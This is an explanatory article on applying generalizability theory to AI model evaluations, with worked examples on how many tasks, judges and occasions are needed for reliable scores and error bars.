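# How many judges, tasks and occasions a capability evaluation needs

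## What does an evaluation score generalize to?

An evaluation of an AI system scores it on particular tasks, with a particular scorer, on a particular day. People usually read the score as information about how the system would do on other tasks of the same kind, with another scorer, on another day. Generalizability theory is the branch of measurement statistics that deals with this inference. Psychologists developed it in the 1960s for educational and behavioural tests, to work out how much of a student's mark comes from the student and how much from the choice of questions, examiners and dates. More recently, researchers have begun to apply it to language models.

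A small evaluation might compare two chat assistants, A and B, on the same 30 prompts from MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 open-ended questions. An AI judge reads each answer on its own and marks it from 0 to 5. This is pointwise scoring; in pairwise scoring, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Each assistant answers each prompt once, and the judge marks each answer once. A averages 3.9 and B averages 3.6, so the evaluators report that A is the better assistant.

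The evaluators would have been just as happy to use other prompts, another judge or another day, and changing any one of these could change the result. Thirty of the remaining 50 prompts might contain fewer coding questions, and A may owe its lead to coding. A judge from another company might prefer B's shorter answers. If the assistants answered again, some answers would be better and some worse, and by next month the provider may have changed the model behind the name. If A's lead disappears under any of these equally acceptable changes, it does not hold for A and B in general.

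In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured the effects of some of these substitutions, using 42 systems and nine AI judges that each scored every answer three times. With 30 MT-Bench prompts, one judge and one scoring, two systems had to differ by about 0.63 points for the gap to exceed measurement error at 95% confidence. This threshold is called the minimum detectable difference, and A's lead of 0.3 is less than half of it.

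### Objects, facets and universes

The object of measurement is whatever the evaluators want to tell apart using the scores. Here it is the two systems. A system is an AI model, either alone or together with its prompt and tools. A facet is any feature of the measurement that could have been different, such as the tasks, the judge, the wording of the prompt or the occasion. "Occasion" covers repeated runs, different dates and changed model versions. A run is one repetition under identical settings. It matters what the evaluators repeated, because having the assistant answer again adds variation that having the judge re-read the old answer does not.

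The universe of generalization is the set of all tasks, judges, prompts and occasions over which someone claims a score holds. A system's universe score is the average it would get over that whole universe, which nobody can observe. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) quotes the field's founding book, which describes the ideal basis for a decision as "something like the person's mean score over all acceptable observations". The decision-maker has one observed score and uses it as if it were that mean.

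The person making a claim decides which judges, tasks and occasions are acceptable. In Robert Brennan's teaching module *Generalizability Theory* (1992), one investigator of writing ability might accept any college instructor with a doctorate in English as a rater, while another is interested in high-school teachers. Both choices are legitimate, but a result for one universe of raters may be of little use to someone interested in the other. The choice of universe also affects measured reliability. When only the relative standing of systems matters, reliability is usually summarized by the generalizability coefficient, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variance in average scores that reflects real differences between systems. With a single judge and an unlimited supply of MT-Bench prompts, Anand puts the highest attainable coefficient at 0.60 if the universe is all nine judges,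 including a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, and at 0.80 if it is the six current models. Anand concludes that a reliability figure is undetermined unless the universe of judges is stated, which seems right.

### Main effects and interactions

Suppose one judge gives assistant A 3.9 and assistant B 3.6, and a second judge gives the same answers 3.4 and 3.1. The second judge is half a point stricter with both assistants. This is a main effect, because it shifts all the scores together. If the second judge instead gives A 3.4 and B 3.7, the judges disagree about which assistant is better. This is an interaction, because the effect of one facet (the judge) depends on something else (which system wrote the answer). Tasks can also produce a main effect, when a prompt is hard for every system, or an interaction, when a prompt is hard for A and easy for B.

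The theory gives each of these a variance component, which is the part of the variation in single scores that is due to one facet or one combination of facets. *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) describes a Californian science assessment in which three raters marked every pupil on five practical tasks, such as identifying rocks or finding out why fish in a lake were dying. The component for pupils, meaning real differences between them, was 0.298. The component for raters was 0.003, and the raters put the pupils in much the same order. The interaction between pupils and tasks was 0.493, larger than the component for pupils. Which pupils scored highest therefore depended heavily on the task, and adding raters would have done almost nothing to reduce that dependence.

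A generalizability study, or G study, estimates the variance components. A decision study, or D study, uses those estimates to predict how precise a planned evaluation would be, since averaging over more tasks or judges shrinks every component that involves them.

The effects a G study can separate depend on how it pairs systems, tasks and judges. In the example, both assistants get every task and the judge marks every answer, so systems, tasks and judges are crossed. The alternative is a nested design. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a course from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), mentions a study in which every teacher performed a different set of tasks, so tasks were nested within teachers. If A and B had each received their own 30 prompts, a lower score for A could have meant either that A was weaker or that its prompts were harder, and the study couldn't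 have distinguished the two.

Crossing does not fully fix the example, because it has only one judge. NCME lists this as "the problem of one". When a facet has a single condition, nobody can estimate its variance or separate its effects from other effects. If the judge likes A's style, that preference looks like quality in the data. The evaluators cannot detect this from their own results, however many prompts they add, so they need a second judge or somebody else's G study.

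### What fixing a facet does

One possible reply is that the evaluators do not care about other judges. They chose this one and will go on using it. In the theory's terms they treat the judge as fixed, which means that every repetition of the evaluation would use the same one. A facet is random when the conditions in hand stand for a larger set of acceptable ones. (Psychometricians have long disputed whether hand-picked tasks and judges can do that.)

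Researchers who study language models differ on whether to treat the judge as fixed or random. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats tasks and prompt wordings as random but the judge model as fixed, on the grounds that people choose a judge deliberately and rarely want to make claims about judges in general. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, treat both human and AI raters of student essays as random because they want their findings to apply beyond the raters they used. Both positions are coherent, but they lead to different claims about how far a score generalizes.

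Fixing a facet raises the coefficient without improving the test. Brennan's module illustrates this with an invented writing test that has three essay prompts and two raters. When prompts and raters are both random, the variance of real differences between writers is .25 and the error variance is .09, so the coefficient is .25/.34, or .74. Another investigator uses the same figures but treats the three prompts as the only ones of interest. The interaction between writers and prompts, which made up .05 of the error variance, then counts as a real difference between writers, and the coefficient rises to .30/.34, or .88. The data are the same, but the investigator can no longer conclude anything about a fourth prompt.

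The same holds for A and B. If the judge is fixed, the result is that A does better according to this model with these scoring instructions. That may be all a company needs if the same judge will screen its products every week. But the summary is misleading if it drops this qualification and says only that A is better. The appropriate error bars also depend on the claim. Messing's intervals allow for new judges, and in simulations they were too wide for claims about a fixed panel. Nominal 95% intervals contained the correct value 99 to 100% of the time.

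Brennan asks students why it makes no sense to fix every facet at once. The reason is that every repetition would then involve identical conditions, so all error would be zero by definition.

### From one error term to several

Classical test theory, the older approach, splits an observed score into a true score and a single error term. That term combines the effects of a strict judge, an unlucky choice of tasks and a bad day, so the theory can't separate them.

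Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963) reinterpreted reliability as how well one can generalize from an observation to a universe of observations. *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) covered the case of two facets at once. *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam, 1972) presented the full theory. *Generalizability Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2020) traces that book to research its authors did mainly in the 1960s. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is the standard modern treatment.

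Separating the sources of error changes the predicted reliability. Suppose the investigator in Brennan's writing test doubles the number of essay prompts from three to six and keeps the two raters. The classical Spearman–Brown formula for lengthening a test assumes that all error shrinks as the test gets longer, and it predicts that reliability will rise from .74 to .85. Generalizability theory predicts .82, because adding prompts does not reduce the error from a rater who favours certain writers.

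The traditional reliability coefficients also fix facets implicitly. Testers calculate internal consistency from a single sitting, which fixes the occasion. Test–retest correlation varies the occasion but keeps the same questions. Correlating two different forms of a test given on two dates varies both, and NCME notes that this almost always gives the lowest figure of the three. An AI evaluation can look very dependable for the same reason if evaluators repeat only the part that hardly varies.

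### Relative and absolute decisions

Which errors matter depends on whether the decision is relative ("Is A better than B?") or absolute ("Does A score at least 3.5?"). The judge who was half a point stricter with everybody left A ahead of B but lowered A's score from 3.9 to 3.4, below the passing mark.

When the same judge scores two systems on the same tasks, the main effects of task and judge cancel out of the comparison, and only their interactions with the system remain. The main effects do not cancel when a single system's score is compared with a threshold.

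| Source of variation | What it would mean in the example | Disturbs "is A better?" | Disturbs "does A pass?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | These 30 prompts are harder than most | No | Yes |
| Judge | This judge is strict | No | Yes |
| Task × judge | This judge is strict about coding prompts, whoever answers | No | Yes |
| System × task | These prompts happen to suit A | Yes | Yes |
| System × judge | This judge likes A's style | Yes | Yes |
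| System × task × judge, plus leftover noise | One answer from A gets a freak mark | Yes | Yes |

Absolute decisions therefore have at least as much error as relative ones, and usually more. In Brennan's writing test, the typical error is .30 for relative decisions and .35 for absolute ones. The generalizability coefficient, which applies to relative decisions, is .74, and its counterpart for absolute decisions, the index of dependability, is .68. The advantage of relative decisions depends on crossing, which means giving every system the same tasks. If each system has its own tasks, differences in difficulty no longer cancel, and the two kinds of error are the same size.

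The gap can be much wider in AI evaluation. Messing analysed ratings from AILuminate, a benchmark from the consortium MLCommons that tests whether a system's responses cross safety lines. Differences in average strictness among three AI judges made up 43.8% of the variance in the overall safety rating. These differences are the largest single problem for anyone deciding whether a system is safe enough to release, but they don't affect a ranking of systems that were all rated by the same three judges.

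A score can be reliable without measuring the right thing. Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. The chapter *Validity* quotes the American professional standards for testing, which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the way people interpret and use the scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but wrong. Similarly, if every judge in the universe prefers long answers, a long-winded assistant will win consistently and the reliability coefficient will be high. Detecting this bias takes outside evidence, such as answers known to be correct. Reliability still comes first in practice, because a score that changes at every repetition cannot be a good measure of anything.

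### What the study is trying to tell apart

So far the systems have been the object of measurement, but the mathematics doesn't require this. Shavelson and Webb report a principle of symmetry, due to Cardinet, Tourneur and Allal, by which any facet can become the object and the former object can become a source of error. AI researchers have widely varied the object of measurement, often while using the same word, "reliability".

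Song and colleagues measured 30 student writers, using two human raters and seven AI raters. Their coefficients describe how dependably essay scores separate students, not which AI model is most capable. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), the object of measurement is a combination of an item and an observation, and the facets are AI models and prompts. A high coefficient therefore means that the scored material keeps its relative standing whichever model and prompt score it. Messing estimates the benchmark average. In the safety analysis, the 141 items are pairs of a prompt and a response from one of four systems, so differences between the systems are part of the variation between items. The analysis gives an error bar for the average rating but does not show which system is safest.

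*CyclicJudge* (2026) breaks down the variance of a single model's benchmark score. On MT-Bench at the default setting, more than 94% of that variance comes from some judges scoring systematically higher than others. Part of it may not affect leaderboards, because a judge's tendency to score every system high cancels out when the same judge scores them all, unlike a tendency to favour particular systems. The two tendencies look the same in one system's scores, so telling them apart requires a study in which several judges each score several systems.

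Anand takes the system as the object and says that Messing and Song and colleagues both take the item, though the object for Song and colleagues is actually the writer. The choice matters because differences between systems can make up little of the variance in single scores, only 4.1 to 4.5% in Anand's analysis of prompts from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark of open-ended prompts. If the response is the object, the difficulty of the prompt and A's luck with particular prompts both count as real differences between responses, so judges can get a high coefficient by agreeing that answers to easy prompts are good and answers to hard ones are poor. When the system is the object, difficulty cancels out and luck counts as error. Two judges could therefore agree almost perfectly about all 60 answers in the opening example without establishing whether A is better than B.

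## How is the required number of tasks, judges and occasions calculated?

The G study estimates the variance components, and the D study uses them to plan an evaluation. Both are based on a model in which a score is a sum of effects.

### The model for a single score

Suppose every system attempts every task, and every judge scores every answer once. The score that judge j gives system s on task t is

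X(stj) = μ + ν(s) + ν(t) + ν(j) + ν(st) + ν(sj) + ν(tj) + ν(stj,e)

Here μ is the average over all systems, tasks and judges, and each ν raises or lowers the score from that average. ν(s) is positive for a good system, ν(t) for an easy task and ν(j) for a lenient judge. The interactions are the parts of the score that the main effects don't predict. Say the overall average is 3.5, assistant A averages 3.8 over all prompts, and a certain coding prompt averages 3.0 over all systems. A's effect is +0.3 and the prompt's is −0.5, so together they predict 3.3 for A on that prompt. If A averages 3.9 on it over all judges, the system-by-task effect is +0.6. The last term combines the three-way interaction with e, the noise that no facet in the study accounts for.

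Each effect is a deviation from an average, and the theory treats systems, tasks and judges as random samples. The effects are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up:

σ²(X) = σ²(s) + σ²(t) + σ²(j) + σ²(st) + σ²(sj) + σ²(tj) + σ²(stj,e)

These seven terms are the variance components. Brennan (2003) points out in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* that the model does not assume normally distributed scores. Analysts make that assumption only when they turn an error variance into a confidence interval.

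### Getting the components out of the data

The usual method is analysis of variance, which starts from mean squares. To calculate the mean square for systems, an evaluator averages each system's scores, takes the variance of those averages and multiplies it by the number of scores behind each one. The result mixes real differences with luck, since the averages would differ somewhat even if all the systems were equally good. Some systems would happen to suit the chosen tasks or the chosen judges. With nₜ tasks and nⱼ judges, the mean squares have these expected values:

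MS(s): σ²(stj,e) + nₜσ²(sj) + nⱼσ²(st) + nₜnⱼσ²(s)

MS(st): σ²(stj,e) + nⱼσ²(st)

MS(sj): σ²(stj,e) + nₜσ²(sj)

MS(stj): σ²(stj,e)

The evaluator puts the observed mean squares in place of the expected ones and solves from the bottom up. For the systems this gives

σ²(s) = [MS(s) − MS(st) − MS(sj) + MS(stj)] / (nₜnⱼ)

and the components for tasks, judges and their interaction follow the same pattern.

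*An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan) includes an exercise with 100 people, five essay tasks and six raters. The mean squares are 6.20 for people, 1.60 for person by task, 0.26 for person by rater and 0.16 for the three-way term, whose variance component is also 0.16. The person-by-task component is (1.60 − 0.16)/6 = 0.24, the person-by-rater component is (0.26 − 0.16)/5 = 0.02, and the component for people is (6.20 − 1.60 − 0.26 + 0.16)/30 = 0.15. The component for people is smaller than the person-by-task component, even though its mean square is almost four times as large, because each person's average is taken over 30 scores.

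This design cannot separate the three-way interaction from noise. If a judge gives A's answer to one prompt a surprisingly low mark, the judge may dislike that kind of answer from A and mark it down every time, or the mark may be a fluke. Only repeated scoring can distinguish these cases, so Anand had each judge score each answer three times. The judge must also produce a new score each time. At first, the service that relayed Anand's requests returned a stored copy of the earlier reply for 99.8% of the repeats, and the noise component came out as zero.

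Rescoring the same answers measures only the judge's inconsistency. If a system answered each task once and happened to answer one well, every judge scores that same lucky answer, and the luck is counted in the system-by-task variance, σ²(st). Luck can be separated from a lasting strength on that task only if the system answers it again.

### From components to error

A D study applies one rule. The average of n uncorrelated effects has 1/n of the variance of a single effect. Averaging over nₜ tasks therefore divides every component that involves tasks by nₜ, and averaging over nⱼ judges divides every component that involves judges by nⱼ. When systems share the same tasks and judges, the error in comparing them comes from the interactions that involve the system. Their sum is the relative error variance:

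σ²(δ) = σ²(st)/nₜ + σ²(sj)/nⱼ + σ²(stj,e)/(nₜnⱼ)

Hard tasks and strict judges also distort decisions about a single system's level, so the absolute error variance has three more terms:

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(t)/nₜ + σ²(j)/nⱼ + σ²(tj)/(nₜnⱼ)

The generalizability coefficient, Eρ², and the index of dependability, Φ, set these errors against the real differences between systems:

Eρ² = σ²(s) / [σ²(s) + σ²(δ)]

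Φ = σ²(s) / [σ²(s) + σ²(Δ)]

The coefficient Eρ² is roughly the correlation evaluators should expect between two sets of scores if they gave the same systems two versions of an evaluation, each with its own tasks and judges.

A noisy test can still classify systems correctly if most of them are far from the pass mark, but Φ does not depend on where the mark is. Brennan describes a variant that does, which adds the squared distance between the average μ and the pass mark λ, (μ − λ)², to both the numerator and the denominator. In the invented writing test from the previous section, real differences have a variance of 0.25 and absolute error has a variance of 0.12, so Φ is 0.68. With a pass mark one point from the average, the variant gives 1.25/1.37, or 0.91.

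The minimum detectable difference between two systems follows from the relative error variance. Each system's average carries an error with variance σ²(δ), so the error in the gap has variance 2σ²(δ). If the errors are normally distributed, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, which gives

Minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2σ²(δ))

Repeated runs and occasions extend the formulas. If each judge scores each answer nᵣ times, the last term of σ²(δ) splits into σ²(stj)/(nₜnⱼ) and σ²(e)/(nₜnⱼnᵣ), so extra scorings reduce only the noise. Repeating the whole evaluation on nₒ occasions produces a model with 15 components. Seven of them enter the relative error, in a formula from Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*. With systems in place of people, it reads

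σ²(δ) = σ²(st)/nₜ + σ²(sj)/nⱼ + σ²(so)/nₒ + σ²(stj)/(nₜnⱼ) + σ²(sto)/(nₜnₒ) + σ²(sjo)/(nⱼnₒ) + σ²(stjo,e)/(nₜnⱼnₒ)

The component σ²(so) is large if an update makes one system better or worse on all tasks, while σ²(sto) is large if a system solves a task on one occasion and fails the same task on the next. Brennan distinguishes the occasion on which people perform a task from the occasion on which raters score it. A study that varies only one of these can't estimate the variance due to the other.

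### The California example

The California science assessment from the previous section shows how a D study works, with pupils in place of systems and raters in place of judges. Shavelson and colleagues analysed 120 pupils' marks on a scale from 0 to 4. The table gives each component for a single score and how much of it remains under two possible designs.

| Component | One task, one rater | Five tasks, three raters | Ten tasks, one rater |
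|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.298 |
| Pupil × task | 0.493 | 0.099 | 0.049 |
| Pupil × rater | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Pupil × task × rater, plus noise | 0.148 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Task | 0.092 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| Rater | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Task × rater | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Generalizability coefficient | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Index of dependability | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

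With five tasks and three raters, the relative error variance is 0.099 + 0.000 + 0.010, or about 0.11, and the coefficient is 0.298/(0.298 + 0.11) = 0.73. Ten tasks and one rater raise the coefficient to 0.82 with ten marks per pupil instead of 15, because only extra tasks reduce the error from the large interaction between pupils and tasks. The minimum detectable difference falls from 0.91 to 0.70 points, which is still too large to separate two pupils whose averages differ by half a point on a five-step scale.

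An evaluator who has a target in mind can solve for the number of tasks directly. A coefficient of ρ means that the variance of real differences is k = ρ/(1 − ρ) times the error variance, so k is 4 for a target of 0.8 and 9 for a target of 0.9. Rearranging the formula for relative error gives

nₜ ≥ [σ²(st) + σ²(stj,e)/nⱼ] / [σ²(s)/k − σ²(sj)/nⱼ]

For the California data, with one rater and a target of 0.8, the required number of tasks is (0.493 + 0.148)/(0.298/4 − 0) = 8.6, which rounds up to nine. At 15 minutes a task, testing each pupil would take more than two hours.

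### Why 0.8?

The choice of 0.8 is a convention rather than a mathematical result. Brennan uses it as a target, as do Shavelson and colleagues, and Anand calls it the conventional threshold, but the worked example in the Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter aims for 0.90. At 0.8, the standard error is half the standard deviation of the real differences. Whether that is precise enough depends on the decision. If scores are normally distributed, about 38% of randomly chosen pairs of systems will have scores that differ by more than the minimum detectable difference at a coefficient of 0.8, compared with about 54% at 0.9. A leaderboard that meets the 0.8 convention can therefore still fail to distinguish most pairs of systems, particularly those ranked next to each other.

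The scale from 0 to 1 also makes it hard to see how quickly the required number of tasks rises. Brennan calculates that going from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more tasks, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more. He suggests using the ratio of real variance to error variance instead, because that ratio always doubles when the error variance is halved.

Another weakness of the coefficient is that it depends on who takes the test. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, observe that reliability coefficients are sensitive to the group tested, whereas standard errors are much less so. If pupils with half the variance in ability took the ten-task, one-rater version, the coefficient would drop from 0.82 to 0.70 with no change in the tasks, the rater or the size of the error. Similarly, adding a few obsolete models to the comparison will raise an AI benchmark's coefficient.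 The minimum detectable difference does not contain σ²(s), so it avoids this problem and is usually more useful for planning.

Setting a target in score points can lead to a very different design. Brennan considers an investigator who wants an accurate score for each Californian pupil and does not care about ranking them. With one rater, a 95% interval two points wide requires three tasks, and an interval one point wide requires 12. The same variance components can therefore lead to three, nine or 12 tasks, depending on what the scores are for.

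### What studies of human performance found

Shavelson and colleagues found similar results when they compared the California study with two other studies of schoolchildren and two of military personnel. In the Marine Corps study, two examiners watched riflemen carry out 35 tasks, including resuscitation and setting up a helicopter landing zone.

| Study | People | Person × task share of variance | Coefficient, one task and one rater | Tasks for about 0.80 |
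|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 50 | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| School mathematics | 105 | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science | 120 | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 26 | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 150 | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

With eight tasks, the California figure is 0.79, so the exact formula gives nine. In all five studies the interaction between people and tasks was the largest source of error, and the components involving raters were zero or negligible. The riflemen needed more tasks than the science pupils, even though the interaction made up a smaller share of their variance, because real differences between riflemen also made up a smaller share.

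Some supporters of performance tests objected that these results came from defining the subject too broadly or using tasks that were not comparable enough. Shavelson and colleagues replied that the interaction was large even within a set of six near-identical puzzles, in which pupils connected a sealed box to an electric circuit to work out its contents. Brennan added that making the tasks more alike could raise reliability, but only by narrowing what the score measures.

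Brennan attributes the finding about raters to detailed scoring guides and good training, and notes that studies by Starch and Elliot in 1912 and 1913, before such methods were common, found that teachers gave widely different grades to the same work. The finding therefore does not automatically apply to AI judges.

High agreement between raters also says little about whether a score will generalize. If two raters mark the same single task, the correlation between their marks is roughly

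[σ²(p) + σ²(pt)] / [σ²(p) + σ²(pt) + σ²(pr) + σ²(ptr,e)]

where p stands for pupils and r for raters. A pupil's luck with that task counts as a real difference, because both raters see the same performance. For California the formula gives 0.84, while the coefficient for one task and one rater is 0.32. Anyone who looked only at agreement would think that a single task was plenty.

The conclusion about tasks later needed a correction, because most of these studies tested people only once and could not distinguish a pupil who is reliably bad at a task from one who did it badly that day. Shavelson and colleagues had one small study in which 26 pupils did two science tasks in May and again in October. The interaction between pupil and task made up 32% of the variance, and the interaction between pupil, task and occasion made up 59%. With only one occasion, the two would have looked like a single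 pupil-task interaction of 91%. Pupils did better on one task in May and on the other in October, rather than having good and bad days in general, as the interaction between pupil and occasion was zero.

In 1997 Cronbach, Linn, Brennan and Haertel argued that this confusion might affect the whole literature. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* (1999) reports a reanalysis that supported them, finding that the large variation between tasks was partly an occasion effect. Test designers had hoped to use fewer tasks by sorting them into similar groups and sampling from each group, but sorting does not reduce the error from performance that varies from day to day. Adding tasks or occasions does, because the formula divides σ²(pto) by the number of tasks times the number of occasions. The reanalysis also changed the researchers' 1993 conclusion that pupils'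 notebooks could stand in for direct observation but computer simulations could not. They now found all three equally interchangeable, within the limits imposed by unstable performance.

In *The Dependability and Interchangeability of Assessment Methods in Science* (Webb, Schlackman and Sugrue, 2000), eighth-grade pupils took hands-on and written tests about electric circuits twice, about a month apart. Including the occasion in the analysis changed which sources of error looked important and lowered the estimated dependability of the scores. This suggests caution about AI evaluations in which each system answers each task once, because σ²(st) then includes some variation that would not recur if the systems answered again.

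The required numbers also depend on the object of measurement. When Shavelson and colleagues used the Californian data to compare schools, differences between schools made up only 7% of the variance. Ranking schools with a coefficient of about 0.80 required either 25 pupils per school and 10 tasks or 100 pupils per school and 5 tasks. Estimating a school's level regardless of other schools' results required 100 pupils and 12 tasks.

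### Why more tasks cannot make up for a single judge

The Californian raters put pupils in the same order, so one rater was enough. If judges do favour particular systems, σ²(sj) is above zero and the calculation changes. With one judge, the relative error is

σ²(δ) = σ²(st)/nₜ + σ²(sj) + σ²(stj,e)/nₜ

As the number of tasks grows, the two terms with nₜ underneath shrink towards zero, but σ²(sj) stays where it is. The coefficient therefore approaches a ceiling:

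σ²(s) / [σ²(s) + σ²(sj)]

The minimum detectable difference likewise has a floor of 1.96 × √(2σ²(sj)), because any preference a judge has for system A's style stays in the average however many of A's answers that judge scores. Anand derives both the ceiling and this floor from the standard algebra. The MT-Bench figures of 0.60 and 0.80 in the previous section are ceilings of this kind.

In the invented writing test, the variance components are 0.25 for writers, 0.15 for writer by prompt, 0.04 for writer by rater and 0.12 for the three-way term. The ceiling with one rater is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. Reaching 0.8 takes 12 prompts with one rater but only five with two. No number of prompts is enough to reach 0.9 with one rater, because the denominator of the formula for nₜ becomes negative. Reaching 0.9 takes 27 prompts with two raters and 14 with three.

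The same argument applies to any facet that the evaluators hold at a single condition. If they use one wording w of the instructions, the ceiling is σ²(s)/[σ²(s) + σ²(sw)], where σ²(sw) measures how far the wording suits some systems better than others. If they test on one occasion, it is σ²(s)/[σ²(s) + σ²(so)]. An evaluation with one judge, one wording and one occasion has all three interactions in the denominator, along with the higher interactions among them, such as a judge favouring a system only under a certain wording, so its ceiling is lower than any of the three separate ceilings. The rule also applies to tasks. With a single task, the ceiling for the California assessment was 0.298/(0.298 + 0.493), or 0.38, even with unlimited raters.

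The ceiling is even lower for absolute decisions, because a single rater's strictness also remains as a source of error. In the writing test, the rater component is 0.02, so Φ with one rater cannot exceed 0.25/0.31, or 0.81.

The ceiling assumes that the same judge scores everything. Brennan also analyzes a design in which each essay prompt has its own pair of raters. Adding prompts then also adds raters, so the writer-by-rater component shrinks with the number of prompts as well, and the coefficient for three prompts rises from 0.74 to 0.76. The number of marks is the same, but the test uses six raters instead of two. Evaluators who have enough different judges can use this design to avoid the ceiling.

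### How far to trust the estimates

A D study treats the variance components as known, but they are estimates, and some are imprecise. The estimate of the variance between systems is usually the least precise, because its precision depends on the number of systems and not on the number of scores. Suppose a G study covers ten systems and measures each of them perfectly. If abilities are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for σ²(s) would still run from about half the estimate to more than three times it. An estimated coefficient of 0.8 would then be compatible with true values from 0.65 to 0.93.

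Adding systems improves the estimate of σ²(s) only slowly. Anand had 42 systems, and resampling still showed an uncertainty in σ²(s) of over 100% of the estimate, compared with about 7% either way for the minimum detectable difference. The 42 systems were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Three configurations of the same model are likely to perform alike, so they provide less information about how much systems vary than three unrelated models would.

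Components that involve judges have the same problem when there are few judges. With two judges, the estimate of how much judges differ in strictness is based on the single difference between those two.

Estimates can also be negative, because the method subtracts one mean square from another. A variance cannot be negative, so analysts usually replace such values with zero, as Shavelson and colleagues did for six of the 15 components in their study with two occasions. A negative estimate may mean that the true value is close to zero or that the model is wrong, so a reported zero does not prove that an effect is absent. This matters most for σ²(sj), because a zero there implies that one judge has no ceiling. An evaluator who gets a zero from three judges should check how large the component could be before deciding that one judge is enough.

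For tasks that a system either passes or fails, the components depend on the scale. Stanford AIMS Lab describes two scales, the probability of passing and the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing. Suppose system A is better than system B by exactly one unit of log-odds on every task, so there is no interaction between system and task on that scale. On a task that B passes 50% of the time, A passes 73% of the time, a lead of 23 percentage points. On an easier task that B passes 95% of the time, A passes about 98% of the time, a lead of three points. A's lead in percentage points depends on the task, so there is an interaction on the probability scale.

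Either scale is valid, but an evaluator cannot use components estimated on one to plan on the other. Benchmarks that report the percentage of tasks passed need components on the probability scale. These include the noise from a single pass or fail, which has variance P(1 − P) for a task with pass probability P and is largest when P is one half. Ratings from 0 to 5 involve a milder version of the same choice, because averaging them treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

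A single error figure can also hide differences between systems. Lee and Harris stress that measurement error usually varies along the score scale, and recommend reporting it separately for different levels. The most important case for AI, described by Stanford AIMS Lab, is a benchmark on which the best systems pass almost every task. The benchmark then barely distinguishes between those systems, but its overall coefficient may still be high because it separates the strong systems from the weak ones.

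## How much does a score depend on which tasks were chosen?

On many benchmarks, a program does the scoring by comparing each answer with a key or running the submitted code against tests. There is no judge to vary, so the error comes from the choice of tasks and from luck in each attempt. With one attempt per task, the relative error variance reduces to σ²(st)/nₜ, where σ²(st) includes the variance due to luck.

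Suppose systems A and B attempt the same 200 coding tasks. A solves 140 (70%) and B solves 128 (64%). The strength of the evidence for A's six-point lead depends on which tasks each system solves.

| | Both solve | Only A | Only B | Neither | 95% interval for A's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks, little interaction | 118 | 22 | 10 | 50 | 0.5 to 11.5 |
| Same tasks, more interaction | 98 | 42 | 30 | 30 | −2.3 to 14.3 |
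| Different tasks for each system | – | – | – | – | −3.2 to 15.2 |

When both systems solve a task, or neither does, the result reflects the task's difficulty and doesn't contribute to either system's lead. If A alone solves u of the n tasks and B alone solves v, A's lead is d = (u − v)/n, with a standard error of √[(u + v)/n − d²]/√n. Suppose A scores 70% and B scores 64% on the same 200 tasks. The confidence interval for the lead excludes zero if they disagree on 32 tasks, but includes it if they disagree on 72. The interval is wider still if each system has its own 200 tasks. Readers who see only the two scores can't tell which of these cases applies, which is a good reason to publish results task by task.

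According to Stanford AIMS Lab, such interactions can arise when a model has memorized a particular question or when a question happens to be easy for one family of models. In either case, the system's result on that task is a poor guide to its results on others.

### Accuracy on the benchmark and accuracy beyond it

The right error bar for a single system's score depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the exact questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all potential questions similar to those. In generalizability theory's terms, benchmark accuracy treats the tasks as fixed and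 generalized accuracy treats them as random.

Both quantities have the same estimate, the average score, but different errors. Let W be the average variance between attempts at the same question, and B the variance between questions in the system's chance of answering correctly. With n questions and K attempts at each,

error variance for benchmark accuracy = W/(nK)

error variance for generalized accuracy = B/n + W/(nK)

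Take a system that answers half of a 200-question benchmark correctly 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time. It averages 70%, B is 0.0625 and W is 0.1475. The 95% margins are:

| Attempts per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.3 points | ±6.4 points |
| 10 | ±1.7 points | ±3.9 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±3.5 points |

Extra attempts at the same questions can remove all uncertainty about the score on the benchmark, but they leave 3.5 points of uncertainty about the score on other questions of the same kind, which only more questions can reduce.

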